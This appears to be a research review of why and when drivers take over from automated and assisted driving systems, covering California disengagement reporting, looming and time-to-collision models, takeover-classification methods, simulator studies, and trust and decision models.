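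These scores measure agreement with people who read the same text, so they can't show whether the text was accurate or complete. Some entries contain almost no information. One from Volkswagen reads "Planner not ready", and one from Waymo lists "a software discrepancy" as the cause. An Uber entry gives the reason as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". The researchers removed Uber's and Apple's records because they repeated the same wording so often. That was sensible for a study of text, but it also removed takeovers that may have been mainly due to the driver's own judgement.

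In the resulting table of 9,511 cases, test drivers started 82% of the disengagements. The table assigns 76% of the causes to the automated system and about 16% to the test driver, a group that includes discomfort with how the car was driving. The boundary between these groups is unclear, because if a car brakes late and the driver feels uncomfortable, one company may report a control fault and another the discomfort. The totals would then depend partly on how each company writes its reports.

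Company style clearly had a large influence on how disengagements were described. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports, because each manufacturer generally reused its own templates. One template does separate the driver's judgment that the car was too close to the edge of the lane from the "root cause" and from the weather and road conditions. However, the root cause it gives is "object, lane detection or other issue", which doesn't identify a specific problem.

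Ward represented each description as a mixture of ten topics, which can preserve several causes. A clustering algorithm then put each description into exactly one of eight groups, which Ward named by hand from their most common words. More than half of the disengagements (3,566) fell into a single group, "Safety Protocol Deviations". Ward divided this group further and needed a "hybrid" category for descriptions that mentioned several events. Six of the eight combinations in the hybrid category included a problem with the car's planned movement. Some reports therefore include more than one cause, but most lack the detail to show how the causes were related. Ward also mentions that researchers who had earlier tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios often had too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

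Companies may not have agreed on what to report. Lv and colleagues read the rule's definition as meant to exclude common or routine disengagements. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

California no longer requires these reports. The last annual set covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies logged more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). New regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. They instead require reports of hard braking, system failures, driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane, and total mileage, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous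 Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting starts on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports, which apply to cars in regular service, are due by 30 September.

A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. California DMV argued that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", which is a fair judgement for a safety regulator, given how vague many entries were. But under the new definition, the public record no longer includes precautionary takeovers, which were the most likely to reflect what a driver wanted.

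In other ways the new data should be more useful. Under the rules the California DMV adopted, a company applying to test without a driver must describe "all contributing factors" behind each system failure in the previous year. Reports of hard braking must include the type of object the car braked for, its distance, and how fast the gap was closing, but they cover only braking by the automated system, not by the driver.

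### Sorting takeovers automatically

Few ordinary drivers write down why they took over, so engineers would like to infer the kind of takeover from the car's data. The simplest approach uses fixed rules. Wang and Zhou used such rules to flag planned manoeuvres for exclusion, and reviewers then checked the video and signals. This kind of filter can discard evidence of dissatisfaction along with the manoeuvre. For example, a driver who takes over to pass a lorry may have spent the previous minute irritated by the large gap the car was leaving, but the rule would flag only a lane change, and the irritation would be left out of the analysis.

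A classifier learns the categories from labelled examples, so it can use patterns that nobody has written down as rules. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* cites an earlier study in which neural networks separated mandatory from voluntary interventions in the Porsche recordings. The researchers didn't use one in their own simulator trial. They had designed the route so that nothing on it lay outside the function's domain, and they treated every intervention as voluntary. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when a car learns from a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier mislabelled a mandatory stop at a give-way junction as voluntary, the car might learn to slow down there every morning, even when the road was clear.

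Even a perfect classifier of this kind would lose some information. A driver who has to brake for a red light still chooses when to start and how hard to press. Braking early and gently reflects a preference about how to stop, which the software loses if it discards the whole takeover as mandatory.

### Searching for the road user responsible

A more ambitious method tries to find out what the driver was reacting to. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, wanted to use takeovers to improve a self-driving car's policy, and to avoid retraining it when a driver had intervened for no particular reason. Their method looks for a road user who did something unusual before the takeover:

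1. A prediction model learns how road users moved in the policy's past training.
2. For each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions about a second ahead.
3. The software compares these with where the road user actually went. If the model gives that position a probability below 0.01%, the movement counts as unfamiliar.
4. The search runs backwards from the disengagement to the start of the recording. The first unfamiliar movement marks the start of the "reason", and the disengagement marks its end.
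5. If nobody moved in an unfamiliar way, the software labels the takeover "casual" and discards it.

In one example, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. In another, with several parked and moving vehicles around, it identified the car that was cutting in. The method can list several road users as causes of one takeover, but it can't list anything else, such as rain, a nervous passenger or the car's own harsh braking.

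To test whether the software recognised casual takeovers, the researchers treated each of 2,400 frames of normal driving as a casual takeover. The software correctly found no reason in 2,221 of them, or 92.5%. Adding a rule that only road users within 20 metres could cause a takeover cut the errors from 179 to 7 and raised the success rate to 99.7%. The researchers also simulated 600 stops for rubbish on the road that the car's perception had missed. The driving policy wasn't at fault, and the software correctly found no reason involving the policy in 94.7% of these cases.

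The test shows only how rarely the software raises a false alarm in normal driving, because none of the 2,400 frames came from an actual casual takeover. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for how often it misses a real cause, although they had reconstructed 200 real disengagements involving reckless pedestrians, cyclists and overtaking cars. The 20-metre rule probably makes such misses more common. At 50 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, and a careful driver will often react to a stationary vehicle when it is farther away than that.

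Software that counts only unfamiliar movements as reasons for a takeover can misjudge why the driver took over. Suppose the policy always brakes too late for queues, and the driver always takes over. The cars in the queue are behaving as they did during training, so the software finds nothing unfamiliar, classifies the takeover as casual, and could discard it even if the same thing happens every day. An unfamiliar movement can also be unrelated to the takeover, for example if a cyclist swerves on the far side of the road just as the driver takes over to turn off.

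Discarding the remaining takeovers is reasonable if the goal is to repair a policy that fails when others behave dangerously. But this would also discard most of the Porsche drivers' preference interventions, because few of them concerned another vehicle. For example, a takeover in which the driver presses the accelerator at an empty roundabout would be a casual case by definition. A manufacturer that trained only on the cases that passed the filter could end up with a car that handles reckless cyclists better but still drives through roundabouts too slowly for its owner.

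## How distance and closing speed lead drivers to take over

Drivers often take over because the car is getting too close to the vehicle in front. Many cars record in their takeover logs how far away that vehicle is and how fast they are approaching it. Researchers can use these measurements to calculate how urgent the approach was, and then check whether urgency explains when drivers take over.

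### Gap, closing speed, time to collision and looming

The gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed is the driver's own speed minus that vehicle's speed. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Looming is one over the time to collision, or the closing speed divided by the gap.

When a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 40 metres behind another travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the closing speed is 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 8 seconds and looming is 0.125 per second. If neither car changes speed, looming rises slowly at first and then quickly. It reaches 0.25 per second after four seconds, when the gap is 20 metres, and 0.5 after six seconds, when the gap is 10 metres.

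Distance alone predicts little, because the time left before a crash also depends on how fast the gap is closing. For a car doing 30 m/s, a 40-metre gap would never close if the car ahead were doing the same speed, but a crash would be 1.3 seconds away if the car ahead were stationary. A 20-metre gap closing at 1 m/s leaves 20 seconds, while a 40-metre gap closing at 10 m/s leaves four.

The term "looming" comes from vision research and refers to the growth of a vehicle's image on the driver's retina as the vehicle gets nearer. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) explain in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* that dividing the image's growth rate by its size gives an estimate of one over the time to collision. In the example, the image of the car ahead is growing by about 12.5% a second. A driver can see this without knowing either vehicle's speed or the distance in metres, which is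 one reason to think that drivers use it.

A short gap to the vehicle ahead can bother a driver even when it isn't closing, and looming doesn't capture this. If a car follows 10 metres behind another and both hold a steady 30 m/s, there is no looming, but the following car is only a third of a second behind, and many drivers would want more room. The usual measure for this is time headway, the gap divided by the driver's own speed.

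Drivers also react to brake lights. In a simulator study of manual driving, *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, people responded faster to gentle braking by the car ahead if its brake lights came on. Slow changes in speed are hard to detect from the growth in the car's apparent size alone.

### How much looming makes a driver brake

Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes on real roads. The recordings fit an account in which drivers start to brake soon after looming reaches about 0.2 per second, or five seconds to collision. In the example above, looming would reach that level when the gap had shrunk to 25 metres. The older approach assumes instead that drivers need a roughly fixed time to react after the hazard first appears, often put at 1.5 seconds for a surprise.

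In 142 of the events, the driver looked back at the road when looming was already at 0.2 or more. The driver began braking within a second in all but one of these, and after 0.42 seconds on average. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as looming passed 0.2. Of these drivers, 80 braked within a second, 20 had already braked, and 22 took longer. Drivers also increased their braking faster if looming was higher when they began to brake.

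The figure of 0.2 probably describes late braking better than normal braking. A driver who slowed down at 0.1 would usually have avoided any near-crash, and so would not appear in the data. Markkula and colleagues raise this concern themselves. People act earlier in less urgent driving. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* found that looming was 0.09 to 0.10 per second, equivalent to 10 or 11 seconds to collision, when drivers signalled to overtake a slower vehicle. It found no significant difference between manual driving, partial automation and a higher level of automation.

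### Real takeovers behind another vehicle

ADAS-TO, the collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, shows how often a vehicle ahead is involved when people use driver assistance on real roads. Wang and Zhou labelled about 60% of the clips as planned manoeuvres, made up of 4,192 turns, 3,090 stops for traffic lights or signs, and 2,581 lane changes. The boundaries between these categories are uncertain, because a second, blind labelling of 325 clips agreed with the first in only 79.4% of cases. The figures below come from the 6,206 takeovers left after the filtering described earlier.

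In 2,031 of the 6,206 events, about a third, the car was recorded closing on a vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement. Most approaches were not close to an emergency. Across the reviewed takeovers with usable measurements of a closing gap, the median minimum time to collision in the five seconds before disengagement was 12.8 seconds. That corresponds to looming of about 0.08, less than half the level at which the drivers in Markkula's study braked. The drivers who took over may have disliked the approach, or they may have had another reason while a slower vehicle happened to be ahead.

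In about two-thirds of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had acted just before disengagement. Yet in 78.5% of the 2,031 closing cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

These drivers did not necessarily make the situation worse. While a car is closing at a steady speed, the time to collision drops by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the driver's car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, at a rate greater than the closing speed squared divided by the gap. In the example, that rate is 25/40, or about 0.6 m/s². If the driver needs half a second to brake that hard, the time to collision will first fall from 8 seconds to about 7.5, and the event will count as one of the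 78.5%. It is also unknown how low the time to collision would have gone if the driver had left the system on.

Recovery was usually quick. Wang and Zhou count a case as recovered when the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. They estimate that the median recovery time was 2.1 seconds and that about three-quarters of cases recovered within five seconds. They had to estimate these figures because in 772 of the 2,031 cases the record of the vehicle ahead ended before recovery. That vehicle may have turned off the road, ending the danger, or the car's tracking may have failed, in which case the danger could have continued.

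A car trained on clips of the seconds after a takeover would often be learning from a driver who is recovering because the car had already got too close. The same driver might have slowed earlier and more gently if they had been driving all along.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers they had selected for small safety margins, unusual motion or a strong response. The most common situation was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, with 323 cases, while 82 cases involved a sudden cut-in. In the rapid-closing cases, the lowest time to collision after takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 m/s².

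In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's log, appeared there late, or didn't match the logged data. Looming calculated from the log can therefore be wrong in the cases where it matters most. A driver may see a car rapidly getting larger while the log shows an empty road, and a program that relied on the log would miss the reason for the takeover.

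### A formula for how hard drivers brake

Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to the drivers' braking after takeover, using 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. The formula belongs to a family of car-following models that Gazis, Herman and Rothery published in 1961. For a car that is closing on another, it is

braking = 3.21 × (own speed)^0.74 × (gap)^−0.22 × looming

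with speed in m/s, the gap in metres and braking in m/s². The gap and looming are those of 0.34 seconds earlier, a delay that includes the car's response and signal processing as well as the driver's. The table ignores this delay.

| Own speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Gap | Time to collision | Looming | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 40 m | 8 s | 0.125 per s | 2.2 m/s² |
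| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 20 m | 4 s | 0.25 per s | 5.1 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 40 m | 4 s | 0.25 per s | 4.4 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 29 m/s | 20 m | 20 s | 0.05 per s | 1.0 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 40 m | 8 s | 0.125 per s | 1.3 m/s² |

Looming has the largest effect on braking. Halving the gap at the same closing speed doubles looming, and the separate gap term adds another 16%, so braking rises from 2.2 to 5.1 m/s². With looming held constant, the gap makes little difference, as the second and third rows show. Speed matters more than the gap, since at 15 m/s the formula gives only about 60% of the braking it gives at 30 m/s for the same gap and looming.

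These values are well above the least braking that would avoid a crash. If the car ahead holds its speed, a driver who is 40 metres behind and closing at 5 m/s needs to brake at only about 0.3 m/s². The formula gives seven times as much, at least at first, and drivers in the recordings also generally brake harder than the minimum. They seem to be restoring a margin they find comfortable, and the size of that margin is a preference manufacturers would like to learn.

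To test the formula, Wang and Zhou fitted it to some drivers and used it to simulate the takeovers of others. The typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres when the simulation was given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 metres when it also had to predict that movement. A well-known alternative, the Intelligent Driver Model, did almost equally well, with errors of 1.35 and 1.84 metres.

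Wang and Zhou chose a formula in which braking is proportional to looming and used the data only to set the other numbers, so the good fit doesn't show that drivers respond to looming specifically. The formula also describes people who had just decided to intervene, and they may brake harder than people who have been driving the whole time.

### Excess looming

Wang and Zhou use the formula to check whether the automation let the car get closer than a human driver would have. They take the car's speed and gap at one moment, simulate one second of human driving with the formula, and compare the result with what the car did. The vehicle ahead moves the same way in both. If looming is higher in the recording than in the simulation, the difference is "excess looming".

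Suppose that in the running example the car doesn't brake for one second. The gap shrinks to 35 metres and looming rises to 0.143 per second. A driver who braked according to the formula would have reduced the closing speed to about 3.5 m/s, with a gap of nearly 36 metres and looming of about 0.10. Excess looming would be a little over 0.04 per second, which is large for this data, where 90% of the measurements were below 0.015.

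Wang and Zhou then compared 619 approaches that came before a takeover with 1,268 in which the driver left the system on. They followed each approach for up to three seconds, in quarter-second steps, and observed 308 disengagements. After adjustment for speed, closing speed, looming and its rate of change, each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20% (95% confidence interval 10% to 31%). The result held when they left out the five drivers who contributed most, and when they timed the takeover from the first touch of a pedal.

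A 20% increase in the odds is modest when the odds are low. Disengagements occurred in about 1.8% of the quarter-second steps, so an extra 0.01 would raise the chance in a typical step to about 2.2%. The 1.8% depends partly on how many approaches of each kind the researchers sampled, so it doesn't show how often drivers take over on the road.

Excess looming also adds little to a prediction of when drivers will take over. Wang and Zhou measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random quarter-second that ended in a disengagement than to a random one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Adding excess looming raised the model's score from 0.756 to 0.765, so it would rank nine more pairs correctly out of every thousand.

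The association could be real even though the gain is small, because excess looming overlaps heavily with closing speed and looming, which the model already included. Excess looming calculated from two other car-following models improved prediction by about the same amount, so the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

Even with all these measurements, the model missed many takeovers. When Wang and Zhou set it to raise a false alarm in about 5% of the approaches without a takeover, it detected 48% of the takeovers, and only 29% at least a second in advance. Some of the missed takeovers presumably had causes that don't show up in the distance and speed data, and drivers also differ in how much they trust the car and how closely they are watching.

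The analysis shows an association, but the late braking may not have caused the takeovers. A driver might have been planning to take over anyway. In 15 of the 308 disengagements, the first recent input was on the accelerator, which doesn't suggest that the car was getting too close. The approaches with and without takeovers also differed in ways the model could only partly correct for. Median speed at the start was 17.2 m/s in approaches with takeovers and 22.5 m/s in those without.

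The drivers were also not a random sample, because the clips come from the researchers' own recordings around Tampa and from volunteers in the openpilot community, who are probably more interested in driver assistance than most car owners. Excluding lane changes also removes drivers who changed lanes because they disliked how their car approached the one ahead.

### Failures without a warning

In road recordings, closing speed tends to vary with traffic, weather and the type of road. In a simulator, researchers can hold these constant while changing how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. They can study spontaneous takeovers by making the automation fail without telling the driver.

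In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues tested 49 drivers in this way. Each followed a white van at 100 km/h, first with plain cruise control, which never brakes for other vehicles, and then with adaptive cruise control that kept 2.5 seconds behind. The van braked six times in each drive. The third and sixth times in the second drive, the adaptive cruise control did not slow the car and gave no warning. During these failures, the van slowed at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s², depending on the driver's group.

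Drivers braked sooner when the van slowed harder. They braked later with adaptive cruise control than with plain cruise control, where they knew the braking was up to them. They responded faster to the second failure than to the first, probably because they relied on the system less by then.

The researchers explain the timing with a model in which evidence for braking builds up until it reaches a threshold:

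rate of build-up = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m

The driver brakes when the total reaches 1. Here k is how strongly the driver responds to unexpected looming, and m stands for other evidence for or against braking. The full model also includes random noise.

In the model, a driver using plain cruise control expects no looming, so all of it counts towards the decision to brake. Adding up looming over time is equivalent to tracking the proportion by which the gap has shrunk. With the fitted values (k = 4.8 and m = 0.025) and no noise, the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by about a fifth, which in this experiment is from 69 metres to about 56. The gap takes 2.6 seconds to shrink that much if the van slows at 4.0 m/s² and just over 3 seconds if it slows at 3.0 m/s², so the same driver responds earlier when the van brakes harder.

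The researchers tried two explanations for why drivers brake later with adaptive cruise control. In the first, the driver expects the looming that a working system would allow, and only looming beyond that counts as evidence. In the second, supervising the system makes the driver less alert, so k falls to 1.6 and the driver waits until the gap has halved.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. The reduced-alertness version fitted the spread of response times better, but it predicted that the delay would shrink markedly as the van braked harder, and the experiment found no significant effect of that kind. When asked what had first alerted them to the failure, 27 of the 49 drivers said the system hadn't handled the situation as they expected, which supports the first explanation. All the drivers used adaptive cruise control second, after about 25 minutes in the simulator, so ordinary tiredness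 could also have contributed to the delay.

Unexpected looming is similar to Wang and Zhou's excess looming, but excess looming is relative to a human driver, while unexpected looming, in Bianchi Piccinini's model, is relative to how the driver thinks the system normally behaves. Suppose a car always brakes late for slower traffic. If drivers compare it with their own driving, they will keep taking over. If they compare it with its usual behaviour, they may get used to the late braking and stop intervening, even though they still dislike it. A manufacturer that saw takeovers decline over the first month couldn't tell from the log whether drivers had come to like the braking or had only got used to it.

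Other experiments on silent failures also suggest that urgency and what the driver can see matter. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) combined a simulator experiment with crash and near-crash recordings and found that visual measures were important for predicting how drivers respond. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined steering failures, where the gap to another vehicle is irrelevant. It classified each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, which is the sideways equivalent of time to collision.

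### Takeovers in response to a warning

Many more experiments use a takeover request, usually to study Level 3 cars. The response time then mainly reflects how long the driver needs to look up, understand the situation and use the controls, so it can't show how much looming the driver would have tolerated without a warning.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It examines the "time budget", which is the time from the takeover request until the car, at its current speed, would reach the point it can't handle. Six of the experiments it lists give the average takeover time for each of several budgets. The distances below are the speed multiplied by the budget.

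| Speed | Time budgets tested | Distance at the request | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 50, 117, 183, 250 m | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 89, 142, 178 m | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 90, 150 m | 2.07, 1.91 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 108, 189 m | 1.75, 1.79 s |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 122, 244 m | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 167, 233 m | 2.10, 2.89 s |

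Drivers usually take over more slowly when they have more time, but the difference is small. At 60 km/h, a time budget five times as long raised the average takeover time by only about half. Averages also don't show that the slowest drivers need much longer than the rest and are most at risk from a short warning.

The best length of warning is harder to establish. Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the warning gets longer, then slowly get worse as drivers start treating early requests as false alarms. They present this curve as a qualitative idea and haven't fitted it to data. In five of the six experiments above, the recommended warning was the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have worked better. The best length also depends on speed. The review cites a study in which seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

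Some drivers react much faster than others to the same event. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, gave 32 people a takeover request either one second before the vehicle ahead braked very hard or at the same moment. When the request came at the moment of braking, reaction times ranged from 0 to 3.3 seconds. Poor visibility may matter less than one would expect once a warning has sounded. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, varied fog, headway and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead for 30 drivers, and found that visibility had no significant effect on takeover control time. Fog could still affect whether drivers take over without being asked.

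The type of hazard can affect how long a takeover lasts more than a distraction does. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment with 38 drivers in which the hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a crashed car that blocked a lane. With no second task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to getting clear of the pedestrian, and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crashed car. They also braked harder on average for the pedestrian. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand changed the average duration by less than a second.

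These durations start when the driver acts, so they measure how long the manoeuvre took, not how quickly people reacted. The two hazards also differed in several ways, including whether they moved and how a driver could get round them, so the experiment can't isolate the reason for the difference. Time to collision is also hard to apply to pedestrians. Someone waiting at the kerb isn't in the car's path, so there is no collision to calculate, but a careful driver may already be braking in case they step out.

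## Why drivers in the same situation act differently

Two drivers can approach the same queue in the same model of car, with the same gap and closing speed, and only one of them takes over. One way to explain this is to treat the takeover as a decision. The driver compares what the car seems about to do with what he or she could do instead, and acts if the expected gain exceeds the effort and risk of acting. In its simplest form, the driver takes over when

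(chance that the car drives badly) × (gain from stepping in) > (cost of stepping in)

Suppose a driver would dislike late braking by 10 points and the effort of taking over by 2 points. The driver should then take over whenever they think the chance of late braking is above 20%. The 10 points depend on how the driver wants the car to drive. The chance is the driver's own estimate, and a driver who isn't looking at the road may not form one in time. Nobody does this sum while driving, but a formula like this is still useful if it predicts what people do.

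### Rating the gains and losses

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled a driver who hears a suggestion from the car and decides whether to follow it. The model needs the accuracy of the suggestions and a rating of each possible outcome. For the ratings, the researchers surveyed 315 people in China about choosing a route, overtaking a slow vehicle, and avoiding a possible collision at a junction. The scale ran from −10 to 10, and respondents were to assume that the car's suggestion was correct. These are the average ratings for the collision task:

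| Driver's choice | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Don't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

If a suggestion is right with probability p, the value of a choice is

p × (rating with this suggestion) + (1 − p) × (rating with the opposite suggestion)

The "actual achieved gain" is the sum of these values over the choices a driver made. The "optimal perceived gain" is the highest sum the driver could have reached.

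Two drivers who rate every outcome identically may still have reason to act differently if they disagree about how often the car's suggestions are right. If the car suggests not avoiding and its suggestions are right 90% of the time, following is worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or 2.1, while avoiding is worth 0.8. At 60% accuracy, following is worth 0.1 and avoiding is worth 2.4. The two choices are worth the same at about 79% accuracy, so a driver who thinks the car is right 75% of the time should overrule it, and one who thinks it is right 85% of the time should follow it.

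To test the model, the researchers showed 54 people a simulated drive on a monitor. A voice said the system was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate, described the situation and suggested what to do, and the participant pressed a key to choose. With no time limit, people took 3.5 seconds on average and scored 15.4% below the optimum. Another 54 people, who were told the system was 90% accurate, had a time limit. They scored 24.4% below the optimum with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4% below with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% below with half a second. When rushed, they followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task and chose the more cautious option more often in the other two.

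These gaps probably do not measure poor decisions. Zhang and colleagues scored participants using the survey's average ratings, so someone who cared unusually strongly about saving time could choose sensibly and still appear irrational. The result for rushed drivers is also puzzling. At 90% accuracy, the average ratings favour following every suggestion, so the extra obedience in the collision task should have raised scores there. The overtaking ratings look odd too. Overtaking against correct advice, which respondents were told might cause an accident, averaged 0.55, while declining a safe chance to overtake averaged −2.74. Respondents may have misunderstood the question, or the published table may have swapped the two ratings.

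The task was also much easier than supervising a real car, because a driver using partial automation usually gets no suggestion or accuracy figure and has to notice the problem first. The experiment does support the modest conclusion that people with time to think rely on automation more when they believe it is more accurate.

### Limits on what drivers see and how fast they act

Bounded rationality is the idea that people choose reasonably well given limited information, time and attention. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, applied it to the first seconds after a driver resumes control. Their simulated driver has three limitations:

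- **Blurred distances.** The driver's estimate of the distance to another vehicle contains random error. Its typical size is √(σ₀² + (k × distance)²), up to a maximum of σₘₐₓ, which it reaches at 150 metres.
- **Aversion to looming.** While the gap is closing, the driver loses c × tanh(looming) points at every step of 0.1 seconds. The function tanh is almost equal to its input for small values and levels off at 1.
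- **Delay.** The car carries out each action up to two seconds after the driver chooses it.

In the earlier example of a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, looming is 0.125 per second. With σ₀ at 0.5 metres and σₘₐₓ at 5 metres, the typical error in judging the gap is about 1.4 metres. A driver with c at 2 loses 0.25 points per step, and one with c at 8 loses about 1 point. In 0.8 seconds of this fairly mild approach, the second driver's losses equal the crash penalty, although a crash also forfeits the 100 points for reaching the destination. The rest of the reward function covers progress, staying in the lane and holding a target speed.

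The researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise its score. They trained it first without the limitations, then with many values of them. To fit the policy to a real driver, the software keeps 20 candidate sets of values, simulates the last half-second with each, and gives more weight to those that reproduce what that driver did. It then predicts the next three seconds and repeats the process as the driver's behaviour changes.

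In the experiment, 41 people with an average age of 23 sat in a full-size car cockpit surrounded by screens. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h towards roadworks and, 4 to 10 seconds before reaching them, signalled the driver to take over. Until the signal, participants were watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. Each made 32 takeovers, and about 27% of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision.

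The researchers tested the model on 200 of those collisions. It predicted 89.5% of them at least half a second in advance, compared with 41.5% for a policy without the limitations and 22.0% for a calculation that assumed constant speed and direction. At two seconds' notice, the figures were 58.5%, 0% and 15.0%. But every case in this test ended in a collision, so a model that always predicted one would have scored 100%. Without a count of false alarms, we cannot tell how useful the warnings would be.

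Sun and colleagues also compared the fitted values with eye movements. When the fitted values indicated unusually blurred perception, the driver's gaze was abnormal at some point in the same period in more than 75% of cases on average. Many of these matches would occur by chance, because the study's definition of abnormal gaze covers at least a third of each recording and any overlap counts as a match.

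The model starts after the driver has responded to a request, so it can't predict whether somebody will take over unasked, but it still helps explain how drivers differ. Blurred perception and delay are limitations that no driver wants. The weight c is harder to interpret, because a driver who brakes early may be unusually alarmed by approaching objects or may like more room.

### Trust and the point at which drivers act

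Trust here means a driver's willingness to rely on the automation. In the decision formula, greater trust makes a driver less likely to think the car is about to drive badly, so trusting drivers should take over less. *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 36 people in a Level 2 simulation, those who trusted the car more took over less often and also preferred it to drive more aggressively.

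The same experiment compared a fixed driving style, one that adapted to the style drivers said they preferred, and one that adapted to their trust after each event. Drivers took over least when the car adapted to their trust. If takeovers depended only on preferences, the car that followed stated preferences should have had the fewest takeovers, unless drivers are poor at stating what they prefer.

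*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* reports a 2019 experiment that gave drivers different amounts of help in following the driving situation. The groups reported similar trust but took control at different times and distances. The researchers had expected trusting drivers to take over later and closer to a collision, but the relationship was weak.

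One reason may be that people use trust questionnaires differently. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) accounts for this by giving each driver a trust threshold and predicting that the driver relies on the automation when trust is above it. In the paper's example, one driver has trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, while another has trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. If a harsh stop lowered each driver's trust by 0.2, only the second would take over.

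Drivers also differ in how their trust develops. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) sorted people into groups by personality, trust and emotion. One group was optimistic about the car and sometimes willing to take a risk rather than take over. Few takeovers by these drivers would be poor evidence that the car had driven well.

### Attention, experience, confidence and passengers

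Drivers can dislike only what they notice. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) predicted with 96% accuracy whether drivers in a simulator would respond to a takeover request, using data from the ten seconds before the request, including eye movements, heart rate, sweating, the car's motion and what else the driver was doing. Attention probably matters even more for voluntary takeovers, because no warning draws the driver's attention back to the road.

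Attention also depends on the surroundings. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), a study of people in an automated car on real roads, found that road features determined how much they watched and how much they trusted the automation. What they did while the car drove itself affected how quickly they could take over. The same person may therefore take over often on a winding road and rarely on a straight one, partly because the straight road leaves more time for looking at a phone.

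Experience with automated cars can increase or decrease the number of takeovers. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people, some voluntary and some mandatory (in response to a request). Doing another task at the same time raised the mental effort people reported for voluntary takeovers. Familiarity with automated cars reduced the effort of voluntary takeovers but not of mandatory ones. By the decision formula, a driver who finds takeovers easier should make more of them, but familiarity can also increase trust, which should lead to fewer.

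Practice may make takeovers smoother. In this experiment, an index of how unevenly drivers accelerated or braked after a voluntary takeover fell from 0.84 for first takeovers to 0.68 for second takeovers and 0.59 for later ones. However, the last figure comes from only 14 takeovers, and drivers who chose to take over at least three times may have been smoother to begin with.

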